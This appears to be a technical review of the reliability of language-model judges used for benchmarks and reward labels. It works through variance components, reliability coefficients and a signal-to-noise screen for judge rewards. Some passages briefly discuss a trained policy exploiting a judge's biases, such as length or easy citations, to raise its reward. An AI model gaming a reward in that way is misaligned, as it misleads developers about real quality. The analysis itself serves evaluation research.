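The model × prompt × transcript share also depends on the task. It fell from .13 to .04 when Hardy and Kim added three more rubric items to the signed analysis. Temperature may also contribute, because they ran the models at temperature zero, which increased the wording effect in the pairwise tests by Feng and colleagues. A replication of those tests with fresh samples again found a wording effect above zero for both judges.

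The effect of a rewording also depends on the judge. Hardy and Kim's prompt × transcript component, which would capture shifts common to all the models, was .00, while model × prompt × transcript was .14. The same change of prompt therefore affected different models on different transcripts. A rewording that has little effect on one judge's grades may change another's, so a developer who changes judges has to measure the effect again.

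There is no typical figure for prompt wording's share of the variance to plan with, because it has only been measured once on real texts, and that measurement was on squared errors. The ranking of the other sources is better supported. Messing found in several applications that the choice of judge was most often the largest source of variance and that further repeats mattered much less. Kishore's simulation gave the same order.

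### Scoring one text instead of a pair

Scoring one text at a time removes the position effect but introduces differences in severity, since the wording of the prompt can easily lower every score by half a point.

When a developer turns two scores into a preference by subtracting one from the other, severity cancels if the same model scored both texts under the same wording. The other errors don't cancel, and in Kishore's components they add up to .386 for each score and .772 for the difference. For two unrelated texts the signal variance also doubles, so the coefficient stays at .74. But answers to the same question are usually more alike. If their signal variance were a quarter as large, the coefficient for the difference would be .41. Scoring the two answers with different models and wordings would bring severity back and reduce the coefficient to .34.

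A scorer can also give nearly every text the same score. Boustanifar and Mansouri told their models to return exactly 0 for political risk if a call made no explicit reference to it. Claude 3 Haiku and a small Qwen model returned 0 for more than 99% of the calls, while the other five models found some risk in 12% to 42% of them. For one call about import tariffs, the Qwen model mentioned the tariffs in its explanation but still scored the risk at 0, whereas OpenAI's model scored it at 0.75. A pairwise judge that can't declare a tie would at least have to rank such calls. In GRPO, a group of answers with identical scores provides no training signal.

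## Safety verdicts and chatbot matches scored by several judges

Messing applies generalizability theory to verdicts on whether a chatbot's reply is safe and which of two chatbots answered better. These verdicts are closer to training labels than essay marks are. The aim is a trustworthy average, such as the percentage of safe replies. The usual standard error of an average reflects only which test items were sampled. Messing's *total evaluation error* also includes error from the wording, the judge, the temperature and repeated calls.

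### The model behind total evaluation error

Each score is a sum of effects:

Y = μ + item + wording + temperature + judge + item×wording + item×temperature + wording×temperature + item×judge + wording×judge + e

Here an item is a prompt and the reply to be judged. Messing treats items and wordings as random, because another researcher could have drawn other items or phrased the instruction differently. Temperature and judge are fixed, because researchers pick them deliberately from a short list. The interactions are random. The remainder, e, combines sampling noise with any interaction of three or more facets.

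The D-study then predicts the variance of an average over N items, V wordings, M judges and R runs of each combination. At one temperature, and without two small temperature terms, it is

Var(average) = σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(item×wording)/NV + σ²(item×judge)/NM + σ²(wording×judge)/VM + σ²(e)/NVMR

Adding items shrinks only the terms with N in the denominator, so the wording and wording×judge terms remain no matter how large the test set is.

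The formula has no term for a judge's general strictness because it describes the average that these particular judges would give. Messing measures the spread between the judges' averages separately. If other judges could equally well have been chosen, that spread also adds error, which shrinks as M grows.

### Three judges on 141 safety items

Messing took 141 items from 12 hazard categories in AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each reply as safe or unsafe. Each judge scored every item under five wordings and three temperatures, eight times each. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe".

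The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, differences between items for 20.8%, the interaction between item and judge for 16.7%, and the interaction between wording and judge for 12.4%. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. Rewording therefore hardly changed the three judges' average, but it made some judges stricter relative to the others. A developer who tests paraphrases only on a panel's average would miss these relative shifts.

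Using three wordings with each of three judges, which takes nine calls per item instead of one, cut the standard error by 49%. The full design of 120 calls per item cut it by only a further 5%. Most of the gain comes from using more judges. The same components imply a cut of about 39% for three judges with one wording, and about 19% for three wordings with one judge.

The advice changes if the judges are treated as fixed. Doubling the number of items would then be the best single step, reducing the variance by 38.7%, according to Messing. When the choice of judge counts as error, doubling the items reduces the variance by only about 19%, because much of it does not depend on the items.

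Judge weakness does not explain the disagreement. Messing had three groups of three judges score 24 of the safety items. The item×judge interaction made up 24% of the variance of single verdicts for the original three judges, 28% for three open-weight models, and 61% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This result does not support the hope that stronger judges will agree on safety labels, though with only 24 items, a few contested replies could account for much of the difference between groups.

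### Why these shares mislead a developer who needs labels

A benchmark reports one average over all its items, but training uses each label separately, so the same source of error can matter much more in one case than in the other.

| Source | Share of the variance of one verdict | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Item × judge | 44% | 16.7% |
| Repeated calls and remainder | 28% | under 0.5% |
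| Items | 18% | 20.8% |
| Judge | about 1% | 43.8% |
| Wording × judge | about 1% | 12.4% |

The two figures of about 1% are derived from the right-hand column. A judge that is slightly too strict shifts each verdict very little, but always in the same direction, so averaging over 141 items does not remove the error. Sampling noise is large in each verdict, but averaging removes nearly all of it.

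Repeated calls make labels more reliable, although they look useless in the right-hand column. With the item as the object of measurement, one call has a generalizability coefficient of about .22. Eight calls to the same judge raise it to about .30, and one call to each of three judges raises it to about .44. Adding seven more runs per judge to that panel would raise it to up to .53 but would barely change the benchmark average.

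Even using all 120 calls per item would give a coefficient of only about .58, because three judges are too few to average out their disagreements over particular replies. These coefficients are low partly because nearly every reply was safe. The same calls give an overall safe rate of 94.2%, plus or minus 2.8 points, if the judges are treated as fixed.

Disagreement on an item can at least help to find wrong labels. In another of Messing's tests, nine people and three judges classified 50 replies to prompts about state institutions as propaganda or not. The judges were run with 45 combinations of wording, model and temperature. Accuracy against the human majority averaged 76.3% for a single combination and 80.2% after averaging over judges and temperatures. Accuracy was 100% on the third of the replies where the combinations agreed most, but 54.6%, little better than guessing, on the third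 where they agreed least. Each third contains only about 17 replies, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

### Chatbot matches and human votes

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Messing had three judges assess 4,676 of these matches under five wordings. A 95% confidence interval should contain its target 95% of the time. The usual interval, based on one judge and one wording, did so less often as the number of matches grew, down to 78% of the time. Intervals that accounted for the other sources of error stayed at 95%.

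More data made the usual interval worse because the interval narrowed while the offsets from the judge and the wording stayed the same. In a simulation with deliberately enlarged offsets, coverage fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000.

Individual labels in the matches can also be checked against the human vote. Averaging over judges and wordings raised agreement from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated each answer separately, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared the two answers directly. Ties may explain part of the difference, because a single judge often gives two answers the same rating on a coarse scale, whereas averages of several ratings seldom tie.

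Direct comparisons gained only 1.3 points from using fifteen times as many judge-and-wording combinations. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the voters, since each match has a single vote and another visitor might have chosen differently. The rest includes preferences that all three judges share.

### Ranking systems or labelling answers

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, makes the system the object of measurement, since benchmarks exist to rank systems. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three prompt configurations each, on a scale from 0 to 5. They scored every answer three times. The relative error in a system's average is

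σ²(system×item)/N + σ²(system×judge)/M + σ²(system×item×judge)/NM + σ²(e)/NMR

The second term does not contain N. A judge that favours one system over another will go on doing so however many questions the benchmark contains. With one judge and unlimited items, reliability can therefore rise no higher than

ceiling = σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system×judge))

On questions from MT-Bench, this ceiling was .60. It rose to .80 when Anand left out three judges included as test cases: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a duplicate served through another provider. With 30 questions, reaching .8 took 25 judges from the full set but only five from the reduced set. A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says which judges would have been acceptable.

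The object of measurement for a preference label is one answer to one question, so the system×item component counts as signal, as the student-by-task component does when the object is a single essay.

Anand's MT-Bench results allow a comparison of the two cases. The variance components are .044 for system, .286 for system×item and .267 for system×item×judge. The published reliabilities imply about .029 for system×judge and .10 for the remainder. The table applies these five components to both objects of measurement.

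| Design | Ranking systems | Comparing two answers to one question |
|---|---|---|
| 30 questions, 1 judge, 1 run | .46 | .45 |
| 30 questions, 1 judge, 3 runs | .48 | .50 |
| 30 questions, 3 judges, 1 run | .65 | .71 |
| 300 questions, 1 judge, 1 run | .59 | .45 |

Using ten times as many questions improves the ranking but doesn't make individual labels more reliable. Repeated runs help the labels more than the ranking, but extra judges help far more in both columns. The ranking needs extra judges mainly because judges favour particular systems, while the labels need them mainly because judges disagree about particular answers. The disagreement component is nine times as large as the favouritism component. The label figures are also optimistic for training, where all the answers usually come from one policy.

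Changing the instructions may take fewer resources than adding judges. Anand compared a general rubric with MT-Bench's own template, which has a ten-point scale and supplies reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On matched material, the template raised the ceiling from .62 to .80 and reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. Anand changed all these features together, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

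Asking judges to compare each answer with one from a fixed model, in both orders, raised the ceiling to .986. This part of the study had only 11 systems and four judges, but the lower end of the 95% interval, .934, was still above every ceiling for separate scores under the wider set of judges. A system still won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one system the difference was 25 points.

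Messing reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about pairwise judging. On texts scored for political ideology, using one judge instead of three raised the variance of the average by 23% for ratings and 101% for pairwise verdicts. But position affected the judges in that test very differently. Depending on the wording and temperature, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose response A in 5–15% of comparisons and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55–71%. Anand removed such effects by averaging the two orders. The studies also measured different things. Anand's ceiling of .986 applies to the ranking of systems, after disagreements on individual items have averaged out, so it doesn't mean that one judge's pairwise labels are 98.6% reliable.

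### What a panel of judges adds

Most developers who use a panel average its scores into one number. In theory, averaging the scores of k judges divides the system×judge variance by k. Anand checked this by forming many panels of two and three judges, and the observed variance was between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted value. Developers can therefore also use the D-study figures for separate judges to choose the size of a panel.

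The judges must be different models, though. The duplicate judge, served through another provider, differed from the original only 1–5% as much as distinct current models differed from each other. Among five open-weight judges, disagreement was also 2.17 times as large between model families as within them, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale. Models from one developer may therefore agree because they share that developer's habits.

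More agreement within the panel improved validity only modestly. On SummEval, a set of summaries with expert ratings, increasing the panel from one judge to nine and the items from ten to 50 raised reliability from .71 to .96. The rank correlation with the experts' consensus rose from .60 to .71 and had stopped improving by the last few steps.

### Rotating judges across items

A panel of five judges multiplies the cost of every label by five. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, propose a cheaper arrangement for benchmarks, in which the judges take turns and each answer gets only one score. They model the scores of one system as

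X = μ + scenario + generation + judge + e

A scenario is a test question, and a generation is one of several answers that the system writes to it. The judge term is a judge's average offset from the panel, so these offsets sum to zero over the panel. With n scenarios, K judges and B calls per scenario, the variance that remains after setting aside the scenario term is

all judges on every answer: (K·σ²(generation) + σ²(e)) / nB

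a random judge for each answer: (σ²(generation) + σ²(judge) + σ²(e)) / nB

judges in rotation: (σ²(generation) + σ²(e)) / nB

Having every judge score every answer cancels their offsets but leaves money for fewer answers. Random assignment allows more answers, but some judges will by chance score more of them than others. Rotating through the judges allows just as many answers and divides them evenly. With only one call per scenario, the judges rotate across scenarios, which need to be shuffled first so that no judge gets all the questions on one topic.

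Zhu and colleagues tested this with five models that served as both contestants and judges. On MT-Bench, with five calls per question, rotation reduced the variance by 27–40% compared with random assignment. The top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of trials with a single judge, 33% with random judges, 27% with all five judges on each answer and 20% with rotation. The single judge did no better with 50 calls per question than with five. On MindEval, a test of simulated mental health conversations, all three multi-judge methods always picked the same winner as the full panel, so rotation had no advantage there.

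Copying the scheme directly into GRPO would do harm because different judges would score the answers in a group, so differences in their severity would no longer cancel. For Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench, the variance between generations was .238, the judge variance .503 and the remainder 1.130. Real differences between answers would make up only 13% of the variance in scores (.238/1.871) if judges rotated within a group, compared with at least 17% if one judge scored the whole group.

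The safer version of rotation uses one judge for all the answers to a prompt and changes judges between prompts. This leaves no offset within a comparison for rotation to cancel. Pairwise verdicts have no such offset either if the answers are labelled A and B at random. The judges still disagree about particular answers, and Zhu and colleagues count that disagreement in the remainder. Rotation doesn't reduce it in any single label, so a label from a rotating judge is no more reliable than one from a judge picked at random.

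Rotation can still improve the dataset as a whole. In the MindEval results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its own answers 0.41 points above the panel's average and scored every other model's answers below the panel's average. If it labelled every comparison between its own answers and another model's, a reward model trained on those labels could learn to prefer Claude's style. With five judges in rotation, only a fifth of the labels would reflect that preference. The main benefit comes from using several judges, so random assignment would do almost as well as exact rotation in a large dataset. With 10,000 labels and five judges, each judge would receive about 2,000, with a standard deviation of 40.

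Using several judges may also make it harder for a policy to exploit one judge's biases. Messing simulated a developer who submits ten versions of a model to a benchmark and reports only the best score. With one judge and one wording, this selection inflated the score by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. Averaging over several configurations reduced the inflation by up to 46%. Reinforcement learning also selects for high scores, but over many more attempts, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

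With 10,000 calls, a developer could have five judges take turns labeling 10,000 pairs, one judge per pair, or have all five label the same 2,000 pairs. Rotation is more natural for a reward model, which can average out errors over many similar pairs. A full panel suits uses that depend on individual scores, such as GRPO or filtering, and also shows which pairs the judges dispute. Neither Anand nor Zhu and colleagues trained a model on the resulting labels, so their experiments don't show which option produces the better policy.

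## A checklist test where an error-free scorer looks unreliable

Comparing judges or wordings takes extra calls, so a developer may prefer a reliability coefficient that needs only one set of verdicts from one judge. Educational testing has several such coefficients, and they don't require gold labels either. Louis Yiven Zhu examined three of them in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* and found that all three can give a low value to a scorer that never makes a mistake.

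### Answers with known verdicts

Zhu wrote a checklist of ten single claims, called elements, for each of 15 science questions. For a question about how refrigerators work, one element is that a refrigerant fluid circulates through a closed loop of coils. Each of the 210 short answers contains a random subset of its question's elements. A different sentence on the same topic, often a common misconception, replaces 65% of the missing elements, so a judge can't rely on length or topic alone. The correct verdict on every element follows from how the answer was built, so the gold labels contain no annotation errors.

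Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which of the ten elements each answer contained. Its output was usable for 180 answers, giving 1,800 verdicts, of which 85 (4.72%) were wrong. Nearly all the errors were lenient. The judge accepted 10.4% of the absent elements and rejected only 0.1% of the present ones. In one refrigerator answer, for example, it gave credit for an expansion valve that the text never mentioned. Its totals out of ten still correlated with the correct totals at .92.

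### What KR-20 measures

The Kuder-Richardson coefficient, KR-20, takes its name from the twentieth formula in a 1937 paper. For a checklist of K elements it is

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) · (1 − Σp(1 − p) / s²)

Here p is the share of answers credited with an element, the sum runs over all elements, and s² is the variance of the total scores. If the elements occurred independently, s² would equal the sum and KR-20 would be zero. KR-20 rises when some answers contain many elements and others few, because this makes the totals vary more. In generalizability theory, KR-20 is the generalizability coefficient for a design in which the checklist elements are the only facet. It predicts how similarly another ten elements would rank the same answers.

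In the gold verdicts, each element is present in about 55% of answers, so the variances of the ten elements sum to about 2.47. The total scores have a variance of about 4.67, which gives a reliability coefficient of 10/9 · (1 − 2.47/4.67) = .52. The exact coefficients are .5231 for the gold verdicts and .5223 for the judge's.

Perfect scoring would have given almost the same figure as the judge's .5223, so that figure alone does not show that the judge was unreliable. The value is low because the elements in each answer were chosen nearly at random, so an answer that contains one element is only slightly more likely to contain another. The same judge scored every answer, so KR-20 has no variance component for the judge.

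The close match is partly a coincidence. When Zhu added independent errors to the gold verdicts at the judge's two error rates, KR-20 fell to .470 on average. The judge's real errors were clustered, with more than half in three of the 13 questions that had usable output. If a judge is lenient several times on the same answer, that answer's total moves further from the others. KR-20 counts the extra variance as signal, so some kinds of judge error can raise the coefficient.

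### The same judge with more or less varied answers

Zhu then simulated answers, varying how much they differed in completeness. Each answer had its own chance of containing any given element, drawn from a range centred on 50%. With a spread of 0, every answer had a 50% chance, and with a spread of 0.8, the chances ran from 10% to 90%. The simulated judge got each verdict wrong with a fixed probability.

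| Spread of answers | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .00 | .01 | −.01 | .02 |
| 0.2 | .11 | .10 | .06 | .07 |
| 0.4 | .37 | .32 | .25 | .17 |
| 0.6 | .58 | .52 | .45 | .33 |
| 0.8 | .72 | .68 | .61 | .46 |

At the real judge's error rate, changing only how much the answers vary moves KR-20 from .01 to .68. A judge with a 10% error rate and one with a 20% error rate get nearly the same KR-20, .45 and .46, if the second scores more varied answers.

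A formula closely matches these averages. Let v be the variance of the answers' chances, which is s²/12 for a spread of s. An error rate of e shrinks this variance to v′ = v(1 − 2e)². KR-20 is then about 10v′ / (10v′ + .25 − v′). With no spread, v′ is zero, so KR-20 is zero no matter how accurate the judge is.

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. It is also why Brennan's essay marks would be less reliable if the students were more alike. Suppose a judge's scores have a noise variance of 1. If it scores three answers that deserve 2, 5 and 8 points, the signal variance is 6 and the reliability is 6/7 = .86. If the answers deserve 4, 5 and 6 points, the signal variance is .67 and the reliability is .67/1.67 = .40. The judge is equally precise in both cases. *Reliability and statistical power* (Krajcsi, 2026) distinguishes absolute reliability, the amount of noise, from relative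 reliability, which compares the noise with the differences between people.

### Why dependability at a pass mark is not accuracy

A developer who keeps only answers with at least five of the ten elements needs to know how often the judge puts an answer on the wrong side of that mark. Brennan's dependability index for a pass mark λ might seem to provide this:

Φ(λ) = [σ²(p) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(p) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)]

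Scores here are proportions of the checklist. σ²(p) is the variance of the universe scores, μ is the mean score, and σ²(Δ) is the absolute error variance. The numerator is the average squared distance between the universe scores and the pass mark, and the denominator is the same average for the observed scores.

| Pass mark | Judge's accuracy | Index, judge's verdicts | Index, gold verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
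| 4 | 96.1% | .74 | .68 |
| 5 | 92.8% | .60 | .54 |
| 6 | 90.0% | .52 | .54 |
| 7 | 91.7% | .61 | .67 |

The scorer in the last column is 100% accurate by construction. Its index is low because the formula treats the ten elements as a sample from a larger set, so the choice of elements counts as error even when every verdict is right. At a pass mark of five, the gold verdicts have a universe-score variance of about .024 and an error variance of about .022. Their mean is .05 above the pass mark, which adds about .002 to both the numerator and the denominator, so the index is .026/.048 = .54.

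Even without this problem, the index would not measure accuracy, because it averages squared distances instead of counting correct decisions. If half the answers have a universe score of .8, half have .2, and every observed score is off by .2, then every decision is correct with a pass mark of .5. Scores of .6 and 1 pass, and scores of 0 and .4 fail. But the index is only .09/(.09 + .04) = .69.

The third coefficient, Livingston-Lewis accuracy, estimates the probability that an answer's result would match its result on a much longer checklist. For the gold verdicts, it is .75 to .85. This estimate is useful to an exam board that writes new questions every year, but not to a developer who will always use the same checklist.

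### Gold labels, varied wording and two error rates

Zhu recommends computing every coefficient on both the judge's verdicts and the gold verdicts. If the two values are close, as with KR-20, the coefficient mostly reflects the answers and the checklist. This comparison helps interpret a published coefficient, but a developer who has gold labels can also measure the judge's errors directly, which is more informative.

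Without gold labels, a developer can still vary the wording of the judge's instruction. Zhu simulated a judge whose scores stay the same when the instruction is repeated but change when it is reworded. Repeated calls with the same wording would give this judge a reliability of 1, but simulated studies with three wordings gave an average dependability of .865, with 90% of the studies between .67 and .99. No one has yet tested a real judge this way.

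Any report of a reliability coefficient should also include both error rates and the spread of the answers, such as the standard deviation of their gold totals (2.16 here). The overall error rate of 4.72% doesn't show how one-sided the judge's errors are. If a developer used these totals as rewards, the policy would get credit for about one in ten of the elements it left out and would almost never lose credit for one it included. Counting errors by checklist line also helps identify lines to rewrite. Five of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those five might remove many of them.

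The error rates may not carry over to other tasks. The study used one judge, and the answers repeat the checklist's sentences word for word, which makes them easier to mark than ordinary writing. The error rate is also uncertain because 30 answers had unusable output, and counting all their verdicts as wrong would raise it to 18.3%. The gold verdicts alone show that perfect scoring can produce a low KR-20, so that finding doesn't depend on the judge's error rates.

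### Does a reliability below 0.7 disqualify a judge?

Choi, Park and colleagues use a reliability threshold to decide whether a model can serve as a judge. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, they had seven models rate summaries, chatbot replies and generated images, each using the original prompt and three lightly edited versions of it.

They analysed the ratings with a graded response model, which comes from educational testing. The chance that an answer gets a score of at least k is

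P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

θ is the quality of the answer as that judge perceives it, and it is the same for all four prompt versions. β_k is the quality at which a score of k or higher becomes more likely than not. α measures how sharply a prompt version separates better answers from worse ones. An answer one unit above the threshold reaches score k 88% of the time if α is 2, but only 62% of the time if α is 0.5. Each prompt version has its own α and thresholds, much as each question in an exam has its own difficulty.

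Fitting the model gives an estimate of θ for every answer, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. The marginal reliability is

ρ = variance of the estimates / (variance of the estimates + average squared uncertainty)

Choi and colleagues accept values above .7, a threshold they describe as a psychometric convention. They take a lower value as a sign that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

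The case for such a rule is reasonable. Comparing a judge with people makes little sense if its scores hardly distinguish one answer from another, and this check needs no human labels. The model also allows for judges that use different parts of the rating scale. When Choi and colleagues gave the judges more detailed instructions, the ratings became more consistent across prompt versions but ρ barely rose, so a vague prompt alone does not explain a low value.

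The coefficient also seems to reflect real differences between judges when they all rate the same answers. When rating the helpfulness of chatbot replies, GPT-4o had a ρ of .84 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini had .67. The four judges with a ρ above .7 correlated with human ratings at .41 to .49, compared with .29 to .41 for the three below .7.

Zhu objects that ρ depends on how much the rated answers differ. The graded response model has the same problem because it scales θ to a standard deviation of about 1 for any set of answers. If the answers are very similar, this scaling magnifies both their small differences and the noise. Ranking judges on one set of answers can still be informative, but a fixed cutoff of .7 is stricter for similar answers than for varied ones.

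Some of Choi and colleagues' results support the objection. When the judges rated whether chatbot replies were understandable, all seven had a ρ of only .34 to .53, although their ratings were very consistent across prompt versions (McDonald's omega between .90 and .98). At least some of these models can presumably recognise an understandable sentence, so a more likely cause is the yes-or-no scale, which conveys little about quality when most answers get the same rating. If quality is normally distributed and a judge identifies the worst tenth of answers without error, its verdicts explain only about 34% of the variance in quality.

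The cutoff can also reject the better judges. For the factual consistency of summaries, the four judges below the .7 cutoff had correlations of .65 to .75 with human ratings, while the three that passed had correlations of .55 to .67.

Changing the rating scale was enough to make a judge pass. On three other qualities of chatbot replies, ρ ranged from .57 to .87 with a three-point scale and from .90 to .95 with a five-point scale. Choi and colleagues themselves suggest adjusting the scale when ρ is low, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a low ρ reflects a fundamental lack of capability. A high ρ also doesn't show that a judge agrees with people. The image judges had ρ values of .80 to .96, but their ratings had almost no correlation with human ones, which is why the method compares judges with people in a second stage.

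### When dependence on the spread is useful

Someone who uses reliability ratios can reply that these ratios are supposed to depend on the answers being scored. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, which deals with ratings by several observers, defines reliability as an instrument's ability to distinguish between patients or objects in a given population. In training, that population is the set of answers the current policy writes to one prompt. If the judge's noise hides the differences between those answers, a low ratio is the right result, even if the noise is small in absolute terms.

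The reply works only if the developer measures the ratio on those answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in its scores, and differences between answers to the same prompt made up the other 26%. The scores correlated with the reference scores at .47 overall but at .27 within prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. If noise accounted for 10 of the 26 percentage points within prompts, reliability over the whole dataset would be about .90, but reliability for choosing between answers to the same prompt would be 16/26, or .62.

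The spread also affects how fast a policy learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that reinforcement learning is slow when the rewards for a policy's likely answers are close together, even if those rewards rank the answers perfectly. They also showed that the same reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's poorly. They measure this separation by the total variance of the rewards, which would include a noisy judge's noise as well as the real differences between answers.

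Even with this reply, KR-20 is still a poor measure of the judge, because it counts the choice of checklist elements as error even when the checklist will never change. The reply also doesn't support a fixed cutoff for models. A ratio below .7 means that the judge, used in that way, has trouble separating those answers. The same judge might do well with a policy whose answers vary more. The ratio can also fall during training if the policy's answers become more alike, so the developer has to keep measuring it as training goes on.

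## Screening judge rewards by signal-to-noise ratio before training

Group-based training compares answers to the same prompt, so a developer choosing a judge needs to know whether its noise is small compared with the differences among those answers. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a way to check this before training. They built the Thomson models at Thomson Reuters, in partnership with Imperial College London, by further training open-weight Qwen models. They used GSPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that, like GRPO, standardizes scores within each group of answers.

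About two-thirds of the rewards came from judges, because a program can check whether a cited case exists but can't grade a legal argument or a draft contract. Discovering during training that a judge is too noisy wastes a lot of compute, since the first stage of reinforcement learning for the larger model took 64 hours on 240 GPUs.

Chen and colleagues distinguish a reward's calibration from its discriminative reliability. Calibration is how well differences in score match the differences in quality that experts see. Discriminative reliability is how clearly stable differences between answers stand out from the judge's own variability. Calibration matters more, but experts can't regrade the answers every time someone edits the judge's prompt, so the reliability check serves as a quick first filter before the expert comparison and a trial in training.

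### The signal-to-noise estimator

The developer chooses a fixed sample of prompts, collects several answers to each, and has the judge score every answer several times with identical settings. Judge noise is the variance of each answer's repeated scores, averaged over all answers.

In training, the judge scores each answer only once. To reproduce this, the method picks one of the repeated scores at random for each answer and subtracts the group's mean, which gives the answer's advantage. The advantage variance is the variance of these values within a group, averaged over all possible picks and all prompts. It contains the real differences between answers plus the judge noise, so subtracting the noise leaves the signal:

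SNR² = (advantage variance − judge noise) / judge noise = advantage variance / judge noise − 1

For example, suppose a judge scores three answers to one prompt twice each:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Variance of its scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 9 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 5, 7 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 3, 5 | 4 | 2 |

The judge noise is 2. The three means have a variance of 4, and picking one of an answer's two scores adds 1, because each score is one point above or below the answer's mean. The advantage variance is therefore 5. The squared signal-to-noise ratio (SNR²) is 5/2 − 1 = 1.5, so the SNR is about 1.2.

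The signal variance in this example is 3, although the means have a variance of 4, because averages of two noisy scores differ by chance even when the answers are equally good. Subtracting this chance variance keeps a bad judge from looking better than it is. If a judge scored at random and the developer called it four times per answer, the means would have a quarter of the noise variance, which would give an SNR of 0.5 without the subtraction. With it, the signal estimate is zero on average, though it can fall below zero in a small sample.

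In generalizability theory, this is a G-study with runs as the only facet. It counts only differences within prompts, so variation in prompt difficulty can't inflate the signal.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is easier to interpret as the probability that the judge ranks two answers to the same prompt correctly, meaning in the order of their long-run average scores. If those averages and the noise are both roughly normally distributed, scoring each answer once gives the correct order with probability 1/2 + arctan(SNR)/π.

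| SNR | Advantage variance / judge noise | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 65% |
| 1 | 2 | 75% |
| 2 | 5 | 85% |
| 3 | 10 | 90% |

The sample can be fairly small. With 50 prompts, eight answers per prompt and four judge calls per answer, the check takes 1,600 calls. An SNR² of 1 would then have a standard error of about 0.11, assuming normal noise and similar variances across prompts.

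### Changing the judge's settings

Chen and colleagues used the ratio to compare judge models, grading prompts, amounts of reasoning, and numbers of criteria assessed per call. They used the same set of prompts and answers for every setting. The ratio depends on how varied those answers are, but a difference between two settings can't come from the answers.

They don't list the settings they rejected, but they describe the practices that came out of the screening and the comparisons with experts. A judge may assess several related points in one call, such as whether a group of claims follows from the same document, unless the batch is so large that grading becomes ambiguous. Small models judge the simpler tasks. A stronger model is used if improving the prompt and rubric doesn't separate the answers clearly enough, and only the hardest judgments use full reasoning.

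The rubrics for legal reasoning, drafting and transactional work have four to six criteria, each scored from 1 to 7. Chen and colleagues avoid a single overall grade because it makes the judge trade off several qualities, and those trade-offs vary from call to call. They combine the criteria with a geometric mean so that strong scores can't easily make up for a weak one. But the geometric mean also magnifies noise in the weakest criterion. If the scores are 7, 7, 7 and 1, changing the 1 to a 2 raises an ordinary average by 0.25 points and the geometric mean by 0.81.

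They use the screen only to reject settings in which noise dominates, not to maximize the ratio. This is sensible, because a developer could easily raise the ratio by rewarding something irrelevant. Suppose the signal and the noise each have a variance of 1, so the SNR is 1. Adding a length bonus that is unrelated to quality and has a variance of 3 would raise the SNR to 2 and make the reward worse.

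### Evidence that the ratio predicts learning

Chen and colleagues call the ratio an "imperfect diagnostic" but say they found it "empirically predictive" of whether a reward later improved in training. They don't report any ratios, a cutoff, or a comparison between rewards that passed and rewards that failed, so nobody else can check the claim or apply the same threshold. The claim is still worth something as a report of experience, because the team trained on many judge rewards.

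Without the signal-to-noise ratios, the training curves don't show whether noisy judges limited learning. In the smaller model, the reward for general legal answers rose from about .87 to .94, and the reward for understandable research reports rose from about .91 to .95. The reward for complete reports hardly moved until late in training, and the reward for transactional work levelled off early. A noisy judge could explain the flat curves, but so could a difficult task, since making a report more complete means finding material that the model had missed.

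A proper test would train on rewards with a wide range of ratios, including some the screen would reject, and compare how much each reward improved. It would also need to vary the amount of training. Sampling noise doesn't push the policy in any consistent direction, so a low ratio should mainly slow learning, and averaging over more groups could make up for some of the slowdown.

Measuring success by the reward's own improvement can also be misleading. A reward that favours long answers may have a high signal-to-noise ratio and rise quickly, which would count as a correct prediction even if the answers got worse.

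The factuality reward shows how a rising score can mix easy gains with harder ones. Its judge extracts claims from a report and checks them against the sources cited in the same paragraph. During the smaller model's first stage of reinforcement learning, the share of claims that their sources supported rose from 47% to 65%. Claims without a supporting citation fell from 13% to about 1%, and Chen and colleagues note that attaching citations to uncited paragraphs is easy to learn. Claims with irrelevant citations fell only from 19% to 14%.

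The final models' good results in several evaluations are only weak evidence that the screening helped. The models had also gone through further pretraining and DPO, and Chen and colleagues describe no otherwise identical run without screening.

### What the screen misses

All the repeated calls use the same judge and wording, so errors that depend on either count as signal. In Kishore's simulation, the SNR would be 3.6 for one model with one wording, but 1.7 if the signal had to hold across models and wordings. A developer could estimate the second figure by repeating the check with a few paraphrases and another judge.

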